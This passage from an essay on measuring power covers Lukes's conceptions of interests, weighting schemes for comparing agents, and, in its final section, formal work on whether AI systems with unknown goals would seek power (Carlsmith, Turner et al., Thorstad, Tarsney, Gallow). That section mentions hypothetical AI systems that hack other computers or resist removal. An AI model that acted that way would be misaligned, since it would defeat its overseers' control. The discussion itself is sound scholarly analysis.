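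An outcome might also matter without affecting anyone's interests, as when someone can destroy a cave painting that nobody will ever see. If so, an outcome's significance doesn't depend only on people's interests. But appealing to such cases doesn't avoid value judgements, because the claim that the painting matters is itself a value judgement.

### Three conceptions of interests

The 2005 edition divides conceptions of interests differently from the 1974 text. The first conception in the later edition identifies interests with preferences, by which Lukes means settled rankings, not passing whims. Preferences are overt if people reveal them by how they vote or what they buy, and covert if people have no opportunity to act on them or no hope of being heard. This conception combines the liberal and reformist positions from the 1974 text, and assumes that people are the best judges of their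 own interests.

On the second conception, people's interests are the conditions they need to live a satisfactory life by their own standards. Lukes's examples include health, adequate nourishment, shelter, personal security and an unpolluted environment. These interests don't depend on preferences, so something that damages your health is against your interests even if you want it. The exact list is open to dispute, and Lukes notes that some items on the philosopher John Rawls's list, such as income and wealth, may matter more in some cultures than in others.

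On the third conception, interests are what a worthwhile life consists of, not just the conditions that make it possible. A person's long-term goals, or their preferences about which preferences to have, may show what their interests are. For example, a gambler may want to place another bet and also wish that he didn't want to. Lukes stresses that people can prefer lives they recognise as worse for them.

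The second and third conceptions can conflict. Lukes gives the example of Christians who refuse life-saving treatment because they believe it would violate God's will and damn them. A court that can order the treatment can protect their health, but may destroy what they value most. Ordering it would help them on one conception but not on the other. But the decision matters enormously on both, so both can imply that the court has a great deal of power over these patients.

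### One town under each conception

Suppose a town has grown up around a polluting steel plant, and its residents have come to accept the smoke. The plant's owner can close it, ending both the jobs and the smoke, or fit filters, ending only the smoke. The town council can close the only secondary school. A researcher divides 100 points among the jobs, the smoke and the school, according to how much each matters to the residents' interests. The points measure how much is at stake, not whether a change would be good or bad.

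| View of interests | Jobs | Smoke | School | Owner's total | Council's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overt preferences | 40 | 5 | 55 | 45 | 55 |
| Overt and covert preferences | 30 | 25 | 45 | 55 | 45 |
| Conditions of welfare | 35 | 50 | 15 | 85 | 15 |
| Worthwhile life, centred on learning | 25 | 15 | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| Worthwhile life, centred on skilled work | 60 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 20 |

If the researcher weights outcomes by what residents vote and campaign for, the smoke hardly matters, and the council has more power than the owner. Some residents privately admit that they would love cleaner air but keep quiet in case the owner moves production elsewhere. If the researcher also counts these covert preferences, the owner has more power than the council. If the weights instead reflect what people need to live well, lung disease counts for a great deal, and the owner's power exceeds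 the council's by much more.

The third conception can give either ranking. Someone who thinks a good life is mainly about learning will care most about the school, while someone who thinks it is about mastering a trade alongside friends will care most about the plant. What the owner and the council can each do does not change from row to row.

Some of these differences come from disagreements about facts rather than values. Two researchers who both identify interests with preferences could disagree about what people prefer because only one of them interviewed people in private. Researchers who both care about health could disagree about how harmful the smoke is. Lukes also leaves open how to combine harms with benefits and how much the number of people affected should count.

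Residents may not know enough to have settled preferences about the smoke. In the 2021 edition, Lukes discusses Javier Auyero and Débora Swistun's study of a polluted community where people lived with "toxic uncertainty". Confusion and distrust made it harder for them to identify what was harming them and to organise against it. A survey of such a community might give pollution a low weight simply because nobody could tell what it was doing to them.

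### Preferences shaped by power

Preferences also make poor weights if the people being compared can change them. Suppose the owner spends ten years persuading residents that the smoke is harmless. Those who secretly wanted cleaner air stop wanting it, the points for smoke fall from 25 to 5, and the owner drops below the council. By this measure, the successful campaign made the owner less powerful. The prisoner who stopped wanting to leave raised a similar problem for weights based on the agent's own wants, but here the wants that change are other people's.

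Lukes cites Sen's example of a survey taken in 1944, the year after the great Bengal famine. In the survey, 48.5 per cent of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5 per cent of widows, although women were significantly worse off in health and nutrition. Sen took this as evidence that people can quietly accept deprivation. Lukes mentions that the widows may instead have been following a norm that women don't complain.

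The difference matters for weighting. If the widows were hiding how they felt, a more tactful interviewer could have discovered their covert preferences. But if they had stopped minding, there were no such preferences to discover, and only a conception of interests that doesn't rely on preferences would give their health its proper weight.

The anthropologist James Scott argues that people in subjection are mostly pretending. His evidence concerns slaves, serfs, untouchables and prisoners, who flattered their masters in public and mocked them in private. Lukes accepts much of this evidence, but points out that it comes from openly coercive settings, where pretending makes most sense. It would be risky to infer from it that people in a steel town with free elections are pretending too.

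The philosopher Jon Elster accepts that people's wants adapt to what is possible, but thinks this happens inside their own minds. He doubts that rulers can deliberately make people resigned. Lukes replies that power can shape wants without anyone intending it, and that some people have tried to shape them deliberately. He quotes John Stuart Mill's account of how Victorian girls grew up learning that submission was their duty and their nature. But this dispute matters more for explaining resignation than for weighting outcomes. If residents have stopped caring about the smoke, it gets 5 points whether the owner's campaign changed their minds or they came to accept it on their own.

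Lukes suggests finding out what people would want if they were freer by looking at what they do when they get a chance to escape. Many of India's untouchables converted at various times to Islam, Christianity or Buddhism, which proclaimed equality, even though they might have seemed to accept the caste system. Women in development groups in Andhra Pradesh soon lost their attachment to traditions of deference. Lukes admits that such evidence is never conclusive. His critic Ted Benton asked how we could know that someone who was free of one party's power had not come under another's. A women's group, for example, may put pressure on its members.

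Dowding (2006), in *Three‐Dimensional Power*, agrees that people can acquiesce in their own domination. He explains this using the intentional stance, a method of predicting and explaining behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to people. On this approach, people have no privileged access to their own reasons. If residents say that they don't mind the smoke but move upwind as soon as they can afford to, an observer can reasonably conclude that they do mind, without a theory of what is good for them. But this works only for wants that still affect behaviour, and residents who no longer want clean air at all won't move.

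In 2005, Lukes made his theory more flexible by saying that what counts as someone's real interests depends on the purpose and methods of an explanation, and that no single set of interests will settle every dispute. An explanation of why workers compromise with employers might use their material interests. A rational-choice explanation might use what people would choose if they had more options. Drawing on Dowding's earlier work, Lukes suggested that if Gary's steelworkers had to trade clean air against jobs, their best interest was to have both. That would have required pollution controls throughout the United States, so that no town would be at a disadvantage.

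### Reporting a ranking without endorsing it

If interests depend on the purpose of an explanation, a researcher can state which view of interests she is using and report the ranking that follows from it. In the example, she could say that if interests are conditions of welfare, the owner has more power than the council. Someone who thinks only preferences matter could accept this statement, just as an atheist can accept a correct account of which foods a religion forbids.

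In 1974, Lukes argued that calling something a person's interest implies that they have some claim to it. That seems true if the researcher simply says that clean air is in the residents' interests, but it isn't true if she says that clean air is in their interests according to a particular view, which she may reject.

A better objection is that even applying someone else's view takes judgement. The researcher has to decide how dirty air can be before it is incompatible with health. She could reduce the need for judgement by weighting each outcome by the years of healthy life at stake, which other researchers could check. A similar rule for a worthwhile life would be much harder to find. She also has to choose which views to report, though she can report several.

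Lukes's conclusion seems right about someone who says, without qualification, that the owner is more powerful than the council, because that person relies on a view about what matters. But a researcher who reports rankings under stated weights can describe other people's values without sharing them.

Relying on a value judgement also doesn't always mean taking sides in a controversy. On all three conceptions, the power to impose a death sentence will normally outweigh the power to impose a fine. Lukes calls the value judgement behind Gary's case, that people have an interest in not being poisoned, "scarcely disputable".

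Dowding wants to make concepts of power as free of values as possible, so that moral and political disagreements become explicit. Suppose two researchers agree about everything US Steel did and what would have happened otherwise, but disagree about whether cleaner air would have been worth the loss of some jobs. If exercising power means acting against people's interests, they may also have to disagree about whether US Steel exercised power over Gary. With a neutral definition, they can agree that the company was able to keep pollution off the agenda, and then argue about whether this was bad for the city. Dowding still thinks some definitions are better than others, since we can judge them by how well the theories that use them explain events.

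Lukes replies to proposals of this kind that we can always avoid a dispute by defining power narrowly and giving everything else another name, such as "agenda control". He thinks a broad concept is more illuminating, because keeping an issue off the agenda can affect people's interests just as winning a vote can. In *Power and Luck*, he and Haglund similarly suggest that rational choice theory, which Dowding favours, excludes questions that a wider approach would let us ask.

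But a neutral definition doesn't have to be narrow. It could include the ability to control an agenda, or to change what people want, whether or not either is harmful. These replies therefore support defining power broadly more than they support building values into the definition. However, a neutral definition can't supply the weights needed to calculate a total. A researcher who wants to avoid value judgements can list what the owner and the council can each do, and can say how they rank under various weights, but can't say which is more powerful overall unless every acceptable set of weights produces the same ranking.

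### Morriss's objection

In *Steven Lukes on the Concept of Power*, Morriss (2006) argues that Lukes was right to regard his 1974 concept of power as flawed, but that admitting this undermines the argument Lukes still wants to defend. Morriss concludes that Lukes can rescue the argument by realising that he isn't using a concept of power at all.

The change in definition does seem to remove the need for a theory of interests when deciding who has power. If exercising power means harming people's interests, we need to know what the residents of a contented town are really interested in before we can say whether they are subject to power. But if power includes the ability to affect people for better or worse, a company that can change what residents believe has power over them whether or not it harms them. We still need a theory of interests to decide whether it has harmed them. The 1974 argument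 therefore seems to be about domination.

Lukes had already conceded much of this in 2005, when he wrote that he had originally defined "the securing of compliance to domination", not power in general. He treated domination as one kind of power, which kept the argument within a theory of power. The 2021 edition retains the original text and adds a chapter called "Domination and Consent".

Even if Morriss is right about the 1974 argument, the argument from significance survives, because it doesn't define power as harm. It is about how to compare abilities of any kind. The steel plant's owner and the town council still control different things, so ranking their power requires weights. Morriss's own principle of importance also requires weights, and he lets them vary with the reason for asking about power. Lukes moved closer to that position when he made real interests depend on the purpose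 of an explanation.

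## Combining weights: whose interests, how deeply, and how many people

Two researchers could agree on how much every outcome matters and still disagree about which of two agents has more overall power. One might add up everything an agent can do, while the other looks only at the most serious thing it can do. Lukes asks whether an agent has more power if it can harm someone's interests, if it can further them, or if it can do either. He also asks how many people the agent has to affect, and how affecting many people superficially compares with affecting a few deeply. He thinks the concept of power supplies "no decision rules" for these questions, so people have to rely on conventions, a background theory or the details of the case.

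In a 1968 encyclopedia article, Dahl called the comparison of different amounts of power "a major unsolved problem". He listed seven effects on people that researchers had suggested measuring, including how many people comply, how quickly they change and how severe a loss they expect if they refuse. An agent can rank high on one of these and low on another. For example, a kidnapper threatens one family with a severe loss, while a tax office threatens millions of people with small fines.

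### A weighted sum

The simplest rule is to multiply each outcome's importance weight by the chance that the agent would bring it about if it tried, and add up the results:

overall power = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

Here w₁ is the weight of the first outcome and p₁ is the agent's chance of bringing it about. An agent who is certain to achieve an outcome of weight 6 and has an even chance of achieving one of weight 8 scores 6 + 4 = 10. This formula is only an illustration, and none of the writers discussed here proposes it.

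The closest published measure may be an index that Riker sketched in an addendum to his 1964 paper. He counted the outcomes for which a participant's action is necessary, and weighted each one by its utility to that participant. He tried this on three voters who hold 50, 49 and 1 votes and decide by simple majority. Without the weights, the largest voter had 3/7 of the power and the others had 2/7 each. When he gave weight only to being the pivot, the voter who completes a winning majority, the largest voter's share rose to 2/3 and the others' fell to 1/6 each.

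The illustrative sum is flawed if p is the chance of success when the agent tries, because p then includes what Barry calls luck. It would be better to let p be decisiveness, which is how much trying raises the chance of success. This makes no difference for judges, because nobody receives a sentence unless a judge passes one.

Suppose Judge A can pass 20 lesser sentences, each with a weight of 1. Judge B can pass only five of these, but can also impose a death sentence, which has a weight of 10. Each sentence is certain to take effect if the judge passes it, so every p is 1.

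Judge A: 20 × 1 = 20

Judge B: (5 × 1) + 10 = 15

Judge A comes out ahead, though most people would rank Judge B higher. If we compare only the gravest sentence each can pass, Judge B leads by 10 to 1. Both comparisons use the same weights, with death counting ten times as much as any other sentence.

### One sentence per case

A judge passes only one sentence in each case, so Judge A's 20 sentences are alternatives. Adding them up is like valuing a £20 note at £2,000 because it could buy any one of a hundred £20 shirts. But Lukes's comparison of power with money suggests why having alternatives still adds some power. A £20 note is more useful than a £20 voucher for a single shop, though not a hundred times more useful.

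We could instead add up the weights of the outcomes that an agent can bring about together, and take the largest total. In a single capital case, this gives 1 for Judge A and 10 for Judge B. If each judge hears 30 cases in a year and only one of them is capital, Judge A's total is 30 and Judge B's is 29 + 10 = 39. Judge B's total is then 1.3 times Judge A's, compared with 10 times when we count only the gravest sentence each can impose.

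This rule gives too much credit to agents who have no choice. Judge C, who must sentence every convicted murderer to death, would also score 10 in a capital case, although the jury's verdict has already settled the sentence.

A measure by the sociologist Georg Karlsson, which Riker describes, avoids this mistake. Karlsson measured one person's power over another by the difference between the best and the worst position the first can leave the second in:

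power of i over j = (highest utility i can give j) − (lowest utility i can give j)

Suppose Judges A and B may also let a convicted defendant go free, which has a utility of 0 for the defendant. A lesser sentence has a utility of −1 and death has a utility of −10. Judge A then has a power of 1 over the defendant, Judge B has 10 and Judge C has 0.

But Karlsson's measure ignores everything between the two extremes. By this measure, a judge who could only release people or execute them would have the same power as Judge B, yet that judge could do little to quiet someone who keeps talking in court. Nobody would believe a threat of execution, but they might well believe a threat of a small fine. Additional alternatives can therefore increase a judge's power over others, especially when they suit different situations. Fifteen more fines of nearly the same size would add very little, so giving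 each alternative its full weight seems wrong.

### The agent's own interests

Lukes counts both the agent's own interests and other people's, but other writers' measures focus on one or the other. Riker calls a measure "ego-oriented" if it concerns the agent's ability to get outcomes that benefit the agent, and "other-oriented" if it concerns the ability to affect someone else. He gives Karlsson's measure as an example of an other-oriented measure, and an index by Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik, which measures a voter's chance of being the pivot, as an example of an ego-oriented one.

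Riker imagines three people who have equal chances of influencing an outcome but can't influence each other. The Shapley–Shubik index gives each of them a third of the power, while Karlsson's measure gives each of them zero. Shapley–Shubik shares always add up to one, so power that one person loses must go to somebody else, whereas Karlsson's measure allows a whole group to have no power.

The choice of whose interests to count can also reverse a ranking based on the weighted sum. Suppose a rich recluse can secure comforts with a total weight of 30 for herself, but can't affect anyone else. A nurse can secure 5 for himself and 20 for his patients. The recluse leads by 30 to 25 if we count everyone's interests, but the nurse leads by 20 to 0 if we count only other people's.

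Whether to count an agent's own interests matters much less for the agents people most often compare. If a minister's decisions affect a million people about as much as they affect the minister, leaving out the minister's interests changes the total by only about one part in a million. Those interests would make a real difference only if we weighted them far more heavily than anyone else's, which is hard to justify unless the comparison is for the minister's own use.

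### Harm and benefit

Lukes's later definition of power covers both helping and harming people, so a weighted sum should include both. But it can't simply count harms as negative. Suppose the operator of a dam can water a valley's crops, worth +100, or wash them away, worth −100. The two would cancel, and by this sum the operator would have no more power than a passer-by.

We can avoid this by ignoring the signs and adding the sizes, which gives 200. Karlsson's measure also gives 200, the distance from −100 to +100. An operator who could only water the crops, or only wash them away, would score 100 under either rule. So under both rules, an agent who can either help or harm people has more power than one who can only help or only harm them to the same extent.

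Giving harms more weight than equally large benefits is difficult because the same act can look like either. *Interpersonal Power*, an encyclopedia article, treats withholding a reward as equivalent to imposing a penalty, because going without a reward is a loss. Suppose a foundation pays for a town's clinic. In the first year, the money looks like a gift that the foundation could decide not to repeat, but after twenty years, ending the payments looks like harming the town's health. If harms count double, the foundation's measured power over the clinic doubles at some point during those years, even though it has had the same choice of whether to pay throughout.

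The foundation's power may really have grown if the town has since closed its own clinic. But Karlsson's measure reflects this without treating harms and benefits differently, because the town would now be worse off without the foundation than it would have been in the first year. A researcher who prefers to count harms double has to say what baseline she measures them against, and two reasonable baselines could give different rankings.

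Threats and offers may also differ in how well they work. *Interpersonal Power* reports the psychologists John French and Bertram Raven's view that coercion provokes a hostile reaction and inducement doesn't. If they are right, a threat could be less likely to succeed than an offer with equal stakes. This would be a reason to give the threat a lower p in the weighted sum, but it wouldn't affect how much weight the harm should get.

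### Many people slightly or a few deeply

Suppose a transport minister can delay a million commuters by ten minutes on each of five working days, and a judge can execute a man who would otherwise live for another forty years. The delays add up to about 95 years. If we measure power by simply adding up the time people lose, the minister has more than twice as much power as the judge.

There is a serious argument for adding in this way. Suppose someone is equally likely to be any of a million residents, all of whom commute and one of whom will face the judge. Their one-in-a-million risk of losing forty years is an average loss of 21 minutes, while they lose 50 minutes to the delays. If they care only about the average, the minister can do them more harm than the judge can. But they may reasonably care more about a small risk of losing everything than about a certain loss of 50 minutes, and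 then the argument fails.

We could instead ignore small losses. If any loss of less than an hour counts for nothing, the minister's total falls to zero. But we would have to apply this limit to everything the minister can do to a person, not to each delay separately, because a delay of ten minutes on 250 days a year for forty years adds up to about 69 days of each commuter's life. The limit also makes the total jump suddenly. If the daily delay increases from 11 minutes to 13, each commuter's weekly loss rises from 55 minutes to 65, and the minister's total rises from zero to about 124 years.

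We could also square each person's loss before adding, so that deep losses count for much more than shallow ones. With plain addition, the minister overtakes the judge by delaying about 420,000 people for 50 minutes each. With squares, the minister would have to delay about 177 billion people, far more than are alive. An exponent between one and two would require a number between these. No fact about power seems able to settle which exponent to use, so Lukes seems right that the choice has to be based on something else.

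The commuter problem differs from Dahl's problem of comparing undergraduates with senators because it remains even if we regard everyone involved as exactly alike.

### Rankings that all reasonable weights support

People who can't agree on one set of weights may still agree on some rankings. Under a more cautious rule, one agent has more power than another only if its total is higher under every reasonable set of weights. If different reasonable weights put the two agents in a different order, the rule leaves them unranked.

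Let d be the weight of the death sentence, and keep the weight of each lesser sentence at 1. Under the sum, Judge B has more power than Judge A if:

5 + d > 20

d > 15

The five sentences that both judges can pass cancel out, so the death sentence has to outweigh the 15 that only Judge A can pass. If every reasonable value of d is above 15, the rule ranks Judge B first. If 12 and 30 are both reasonable, it doesn't rank the judges. A value below 15 seems hard to defend when the lesser sentences are fines and short prison terms, but it is easier to defend when they include decades in prison.

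The figure of 15 also depends on how we divide the lesser sentences. If we split each of them into two and give both halves a weight of 1, Judge A has 40 and Judge B has 10 + d, so d has to exceed 30. If we give each half a weight of 1/2 instead, the figure returns to 15. People therefore have to use the same list of outcomes to tell whether they agree about the weights.

It also matters whether they use the same rule for combining weights. If we compare only the gravest sentences, Judge B ranks higher whenever d is above 1. We could be even more cautious and require every reasonable rule to give the same ranking. If the only rules we consider are the sum and the gravest sentence, Judge B passes this test when d is above 15.

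If we treat all non-negative weights as reasonable, we get the inclusion ordering again, which ranks few pairs of agents. Excluding some weights lets us rank more pairs. Each exclusion is a value judgement, though hardly anyone would object to excluding weights that make a parking fine matter more than an execution.

Bertrand Russell, in *Power* (1938), gives an example in which such exclusions don't help much. Two artists both want to paint good pictures and become rich, but one succeeds only at the painting and the other only at becoming rich. Russell says we can't tell which has more power. Someone could reasonably care more about art than money, or the reverse, so the cautious rule doesn't rank them either. Russell adds that, roughly, someone who achieves many intended effects still has more power than someone who achieves only a few. That comparison is safe when the difference is so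 large that no reasonable weights would reverse it.

Dahl and his colleagues used a similar test when they ranked US senators. They compared senators in pairs and measured each one's influence twice, once for motions the other supported and once for motions the other opposed. One senator ranked above another only if he had more influence both times.

Suppose the Senate passes 90 per cent of the motions that both George and Knowland support, 70 per cent of those that only George supports, 40 per cent of those that only Knowland supports, and 10 per cent of those that neither supports. George's support raises the chance of passing from 40 to 90 per cent when Knowland is in favour, and from 10 to 70 per cent when Knowland is opposed. Knowland's support raises it from 70 to 90 per cent when George is in favour, and from 10 to 40 per cent when George is opposed. George's support therefore adds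 more in both cases, by 50 points to 20 when the other senator is in favour and by 60 to 30 when the other is opposed.

The two comparisons always agree unless a senator's support makes a motion less likely to pass. Both depend only on whether the Senate passes more of the motions that George alone supports than of those that Knowland alone supports. Reasonable sets of importance weights, however, can disagree.

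A less cautious rule would follow the ranking that most sets of weights support, but this can go round in a circle. Suppose we compare a hospital board, a police chief and a school board using three sets of weights:

| Weights that put first | Most power | Second | Least power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Hospital board | Police chief | School board |
| Safety | Police chief | School board | Hospital board |
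| Learning | School board | Hospital board | Police chief |

Two of the three sets rank the hospital board above the police chief, two rank the police chief above the school board, and two rank the school board above the hospital board. Requiring all the sets to agree can't produce a circle like this, because if they all rank A above B and B above C, they all rank A above C.

### Cost, resistance and limited resources

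The weighted sum doesn't include what an agent has to give up to bring about an outcome. In *Measurement of social power, opportunity costs, and the theory of two‐person bargaining*, Harsanyi (1962) argued that an adequate measure of A's power over B has to include not only changes in B's behaviour but also what A gives up to acquire or use that power, and what B would lose by refusing to comply. Dahl illustrates what A gives up with a $100 campaign contribution, which is a heavy sacrifice for a poor donor but hardly noticeable to a rich one. Lukes adds that people who get what they want without having to act may give up almost nothing.

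We could subtract the agent's costs from the sum, but then we would have to decide which costs to include. Dahl says that Harsanyi's measure could in principle cover psychological costs of all kinds. If so, a judge who would lose sleep over a death sentence would have less power than a callous colleague with the same authority. That seems wrong, because both can impose the same sentence.

It seems better to account for the resources an agent uses up, since these limit what else it can do. Suppose a party leader has ten favours to call in. Passing a housing bill, which has a weight of 9, would take six favours. Passing a school bill or a transport bill, which have weights of 6 each, would take five favours each. The leader could pass any one of the three, so the sum of their weights is 21. But ten favours are only enough for the housing bill alone or the other two together, so the largest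 total the leader can achieve is 12. A rival with 16 favours could pass all three and achieve 21, yet the sum is the same for both.

Harsanyi's second cost, the cost of refusing, helps explain why the death sentence gives Judge B so much power over defendants. Suppose a defendant is deciding whether to plead guilty in return for a lesser sentence. Fifteen more kinds of fine would hardly raise the cost of refusing, but a one-in-five chance of death has an expected weight of 2, twice the weight of the worst sentence Judge A could pass. The gravest sentence is therefore a better guide to a judge's power over a defendant than the sum of all the weights, provided the defendant thinks the judge might really impose that sentence.

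Resistance affects the chance of success. Who Rules America's *studying power* quotes Max Weber's definition of power as the chance that people can realise their will even when others resist. Suppose one government can pass any bill that nobody opposes but no others, while another has a 60 per cent chance of passing any bill. If one bill in ten meets opposition, the first government passes 90 per cent of its bills and the second passes 60 per cent.

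But people tend to resist more when more is at stake. Suppose the nine bills that nobody opposes each have a weight of 1, and the opposed bill has a weight of 20. The first government then scores 9, and the second scores 0.6 × 29 = 17.4. Multiplying the total weight of the bills by the first government's average success rate would give that government 0.9 × 29 = 26.1, wrongly ranking it above the second.

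## Judging an AI system's power by its own possible goals

When people who study the risks of advanced AI discuss power, they usually want to predict whether a system that nobody has built yet would try to gain it. They don't know what the system's final goals would be, meaning what it would value for its own sake, so they can't weight outcomes by those goals. Instead, they consider a wide range of goals the system might have.

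Weights based on human interests wouldn't help much in predicting what an AI system will try to acquire. Suppose a system can acquire either a large amount of computing power or a town's medical records. The records matter far more to the residents. But the computing power would help the system whether it wanted to prove theorems, win at chess or design bridges, while the records would help with only a few goals. Predicting its choice requires considering what it might want, and the residents' interests are relevant only if the system is likely to care about the town.

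### Power as what helps with many goals

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) uses "power" to mean roughly whatever helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of objectives in a given environment. Its examples include money, energy, skilled labour and social influence. Carlsmith suggests that "options-seeking" might be a less misleading term than "power-seeking", because an agent with more options is more likely to have one that suits its goals.

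He illustrates this with an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders got rewards only for staying out of sight, and the seekers only for seeing them. Both teams still learned to take control of the blocks and ramps. The hiders blocked the entrances to their room, the seekers used a ramp to get in, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramp away before the seekers could reach it. The hiders had no direct use for the ramp, but controlling it helped either team.

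Carlsmith distinguishes seeking power from causing harm. He imagines a system that should supply electricity to two towns but, because of a fault in its objectives, supplies only one of them during certain storms. This could be very bad for the other town, but he thinks such a system is much less dangerous than one that hacks into other computers or resists being removed, because people can more easily contain a system that doesn't try to gain or keep power.

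He says that power is useful for achieving objectives "almost by definition", but treats it as an empirical question whether systems with faulty objectives will seek it. For example, training might produce an electricity system that never considers plans for gaining power, even when those plans would work.

### An average over possible goals

For a more formal definition, Carlsmith refers readers to Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, which appeared in conference proceedings in 2021. They model an agent that moves between a finite number of states by choosing actions. A reward function, R, represents its goal by giving each state a number. Their measure of the agent's power in state s is:

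POWER(s, D) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(R, s) − R(s)]

Here V(R, s) is the most reward the agent could collect from s onwards if its goal were R. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. D is a probability distribution over the reward functions the agent might have, and E is the average over D. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't control that. The factor at the front turns a total over all future steps into an average per step.

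An agent's power is how well it could do, on average, over the goals it might have. Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, independently of the others. A switched-off system stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2. A system that can settle in either of two states will pick the better one, which raises its power to 2/3, and a third state raises it to 3/4. In this example, power depends only on how many states the system can settle in, because their rewards all have the same distribution. Arrow's method of valuing menus works in much the same way, and leads to counting options for the same reason.

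The system's power is 2/3 whether the two states are two screensavers or a city with and without electricity, because the distribution doesn't favour any state over another. Turner and colleagues are trying to work out which states a system with unknown goals would try to reach. Their measure would be absurd if it were meant to show how much the city's residents have to fear from the system.

Even for that purpose, an action that leads to more power isn't always more likely to be chosen. For example, a traveller may want to visit any one of three towns. One road leads to a junction with access to all three, and another leads more directly to just two of them. The junction gives the traveller more power, but the direct road is better two times out of three. Turner and colleagues prove a similar result with an example in which the action leading to more power (3/4 rather than 2/3) is best for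 only a third of reward functions.

The measure also assumes that the agent always finds the best course of action. Some choice of numbers would win the lottery, so by this measure anyone who can buy a ticket has the power to win it. To avoid this, Turner and colleagues offer a variant based on the best course of action the agent knows about.

### Changing the distribution of goals

How much power an agent has in a state depends on D, the distribution over its possible goals. If D includes only the goal of being switched off, the agent has the most power possible when it is switched off, and none in a state with a thousand options but no off switch.

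Turner and colleagues try to make their conclusions less dependent on D by rearranging which states get which rewards. Suppose a system can either switch itself off or enter a building with two rooms and settle in either. If only being off is rewarded, the system does better by switching itself off. If we move the reward to either room, it does better by entering the building, so entering is better under two of the three arrangements. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that if one state's options include a relabelled copy of another's, at least as many arrangements give the first state more power than the second as give it less. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) extends the results about power-seeking from agents that choose perfectly to a wide range of other ways of making decisions.

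In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects that we can learn little from these rearrangements about what an actual agent will do. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become one. If he could also blackmail or murder her, most arrangements of his values would favour a crime, yet he would be hardly any more likely to commit one.

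The objection seems right for agents whose upbringing or training we know something about. Turner and colleagues accept part of it, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function but that this may be hard. Their result is more informative when we can infer almost nothing about a system's goals from its training.

Thorstad also describes a problem that affects even those systems. Suppose we replace the switched-off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the system only counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the system does best by going there under most arrangements of rewards. We could reply that a sensible system would value all the sheep-counting states about equally, so their number shouldn't matter. But then it is unclear why the number of states should matter when the alternative is being switched off.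 Dividing the thermostat's settings more finely increased the official's power in the same way.

### Power as a set of lotteries

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defines an agent as more powerful when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries. A lottery is the set of probabilities that a plan gives to the possible outcomes. This definition does not average over goals.

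He then asks how an agent with unknown goals would choose between two positions, A and B. He assumes that it maximises expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes to the agent, weighted by how likely each one is. He also assumes that we have no reason to think the agent favours any particular outcome, that we can't rule out any set of values, and that it almost certainly isn't indifferent between all the outcomes.

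Tarsney considers four ways in which A could give an agent more power than B:

| Relation | A gives more power than B if | The agent's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A offers all of B's lotteries and others besides | More likely to be A than B |
| Interiority | All of B's lotteries are strictly inside A's range | Almost certain to be A |
| Permuted inclusion | A offers all of B's lotteries and others besides, once we relabel the outcomes | At least as likely to be A as B |
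| Permuted interiority | All of B's lotteries are strictly inside A's range, once we relabel the outcomes | More likely to be A than B |

Inclusion is the same ordering as before, applied to lotteries. Suppose position B offers only a fair coin toss between outcomes x and y, while position A offers either the toss or x for certain. An agent that prefers x will choose A, while one that prefers y would toss the coin in either position and so has no reason to prefer A or B. If half of all agents prefer x, and the rest prefer y and pick a position at random, three quarters will choose A.

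Interiority is more demanding. Starting from any of B's lotteries, A has to let the agent move a little probability from any outcome to any other. Suppose B gives each of three outcomes a 1/3 chance, while A lets the agent raise any one of them to 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others. Every agent that isn't indifferent between all three outcomes will do better with A.

The other two relations allow relabelling because, if we don't know an agent's goals, it shouldn't matter which outcomes it can bring about. Relabelling weakens the prediction, though. In one of Tarsney's examples, B offers a single lottery, with chances of 1/2 for x, 1/3 for y and 1/6 for z. A offers two lotteries, one with chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, and the other with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. If we swap the labels x and y, A includes B's lottery and adds another, so it gives more power by permuted inclusion. But z has the same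 chance in all three lotteries, so agents that prefer x to y will choose B and agents that prefer y to x will choose A. We have no reason to expect more of one kind than the other.

### Is it trivial that power is useful?

As the philosopher Dmitri Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence*, some definitions of power make its usefulness a tautology. If power is the ability to pursue your own ends effectively and without cost, then more of it is useful to you by definition. He says that birthday candles and the ability to dance the Macarena are useful in the same sense, provided they cost nothing, but we shouldn't conclude that superintelligent machines will carry birthday candles. What counts as power in this sense also depends on an agent's ends, so an AI system could gain it without humanity losing any.

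Tarsney replies that Gallow's definition depends on the agent's own ends, whereas his relations depend only on the available lotteries. He agrees that his first two results are elementary, but finds them interesting for two reasons. First, an agent may make a sacrifice or take a risk to reach a more powerful position, and will always take a small enough risk if the position gives more power by interiority. Second, the results support more specific predictions. A system that no longer exists can't affect anything, and a system that survives can usually get the same lottery by doing nothing, so survival usually gives it at least as many lotteries. Free information never reduces the range of available lotteries, because the system can ignore it.

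This reply works better for interiority than for inclusion. A free birthday candle may well add a lottery without removing any. If so, it increases power by inclusion, and an agent with unknown goals is slightly more likely to accept it than refuse it, which is close to Gallow's complaint. Interiority requires that an option help the agent shift probability from every outcome to every other, and a candle won't do that. Money and computing power come closer, though Tarsney admits that treating them as useful for every end is an idealisation. He also concedes that real choices will rarely, if ever, satisfy inclusion or interiority, since most actions rule something out.

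Gallow has a further objection, which doesn't depend on the definition. Power can be useful without being worth the effort of getting it. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he doesn't try to become one, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. An AI system might likewise prefer to keep calculating the digits of π rather than pause to seize the world's resources.

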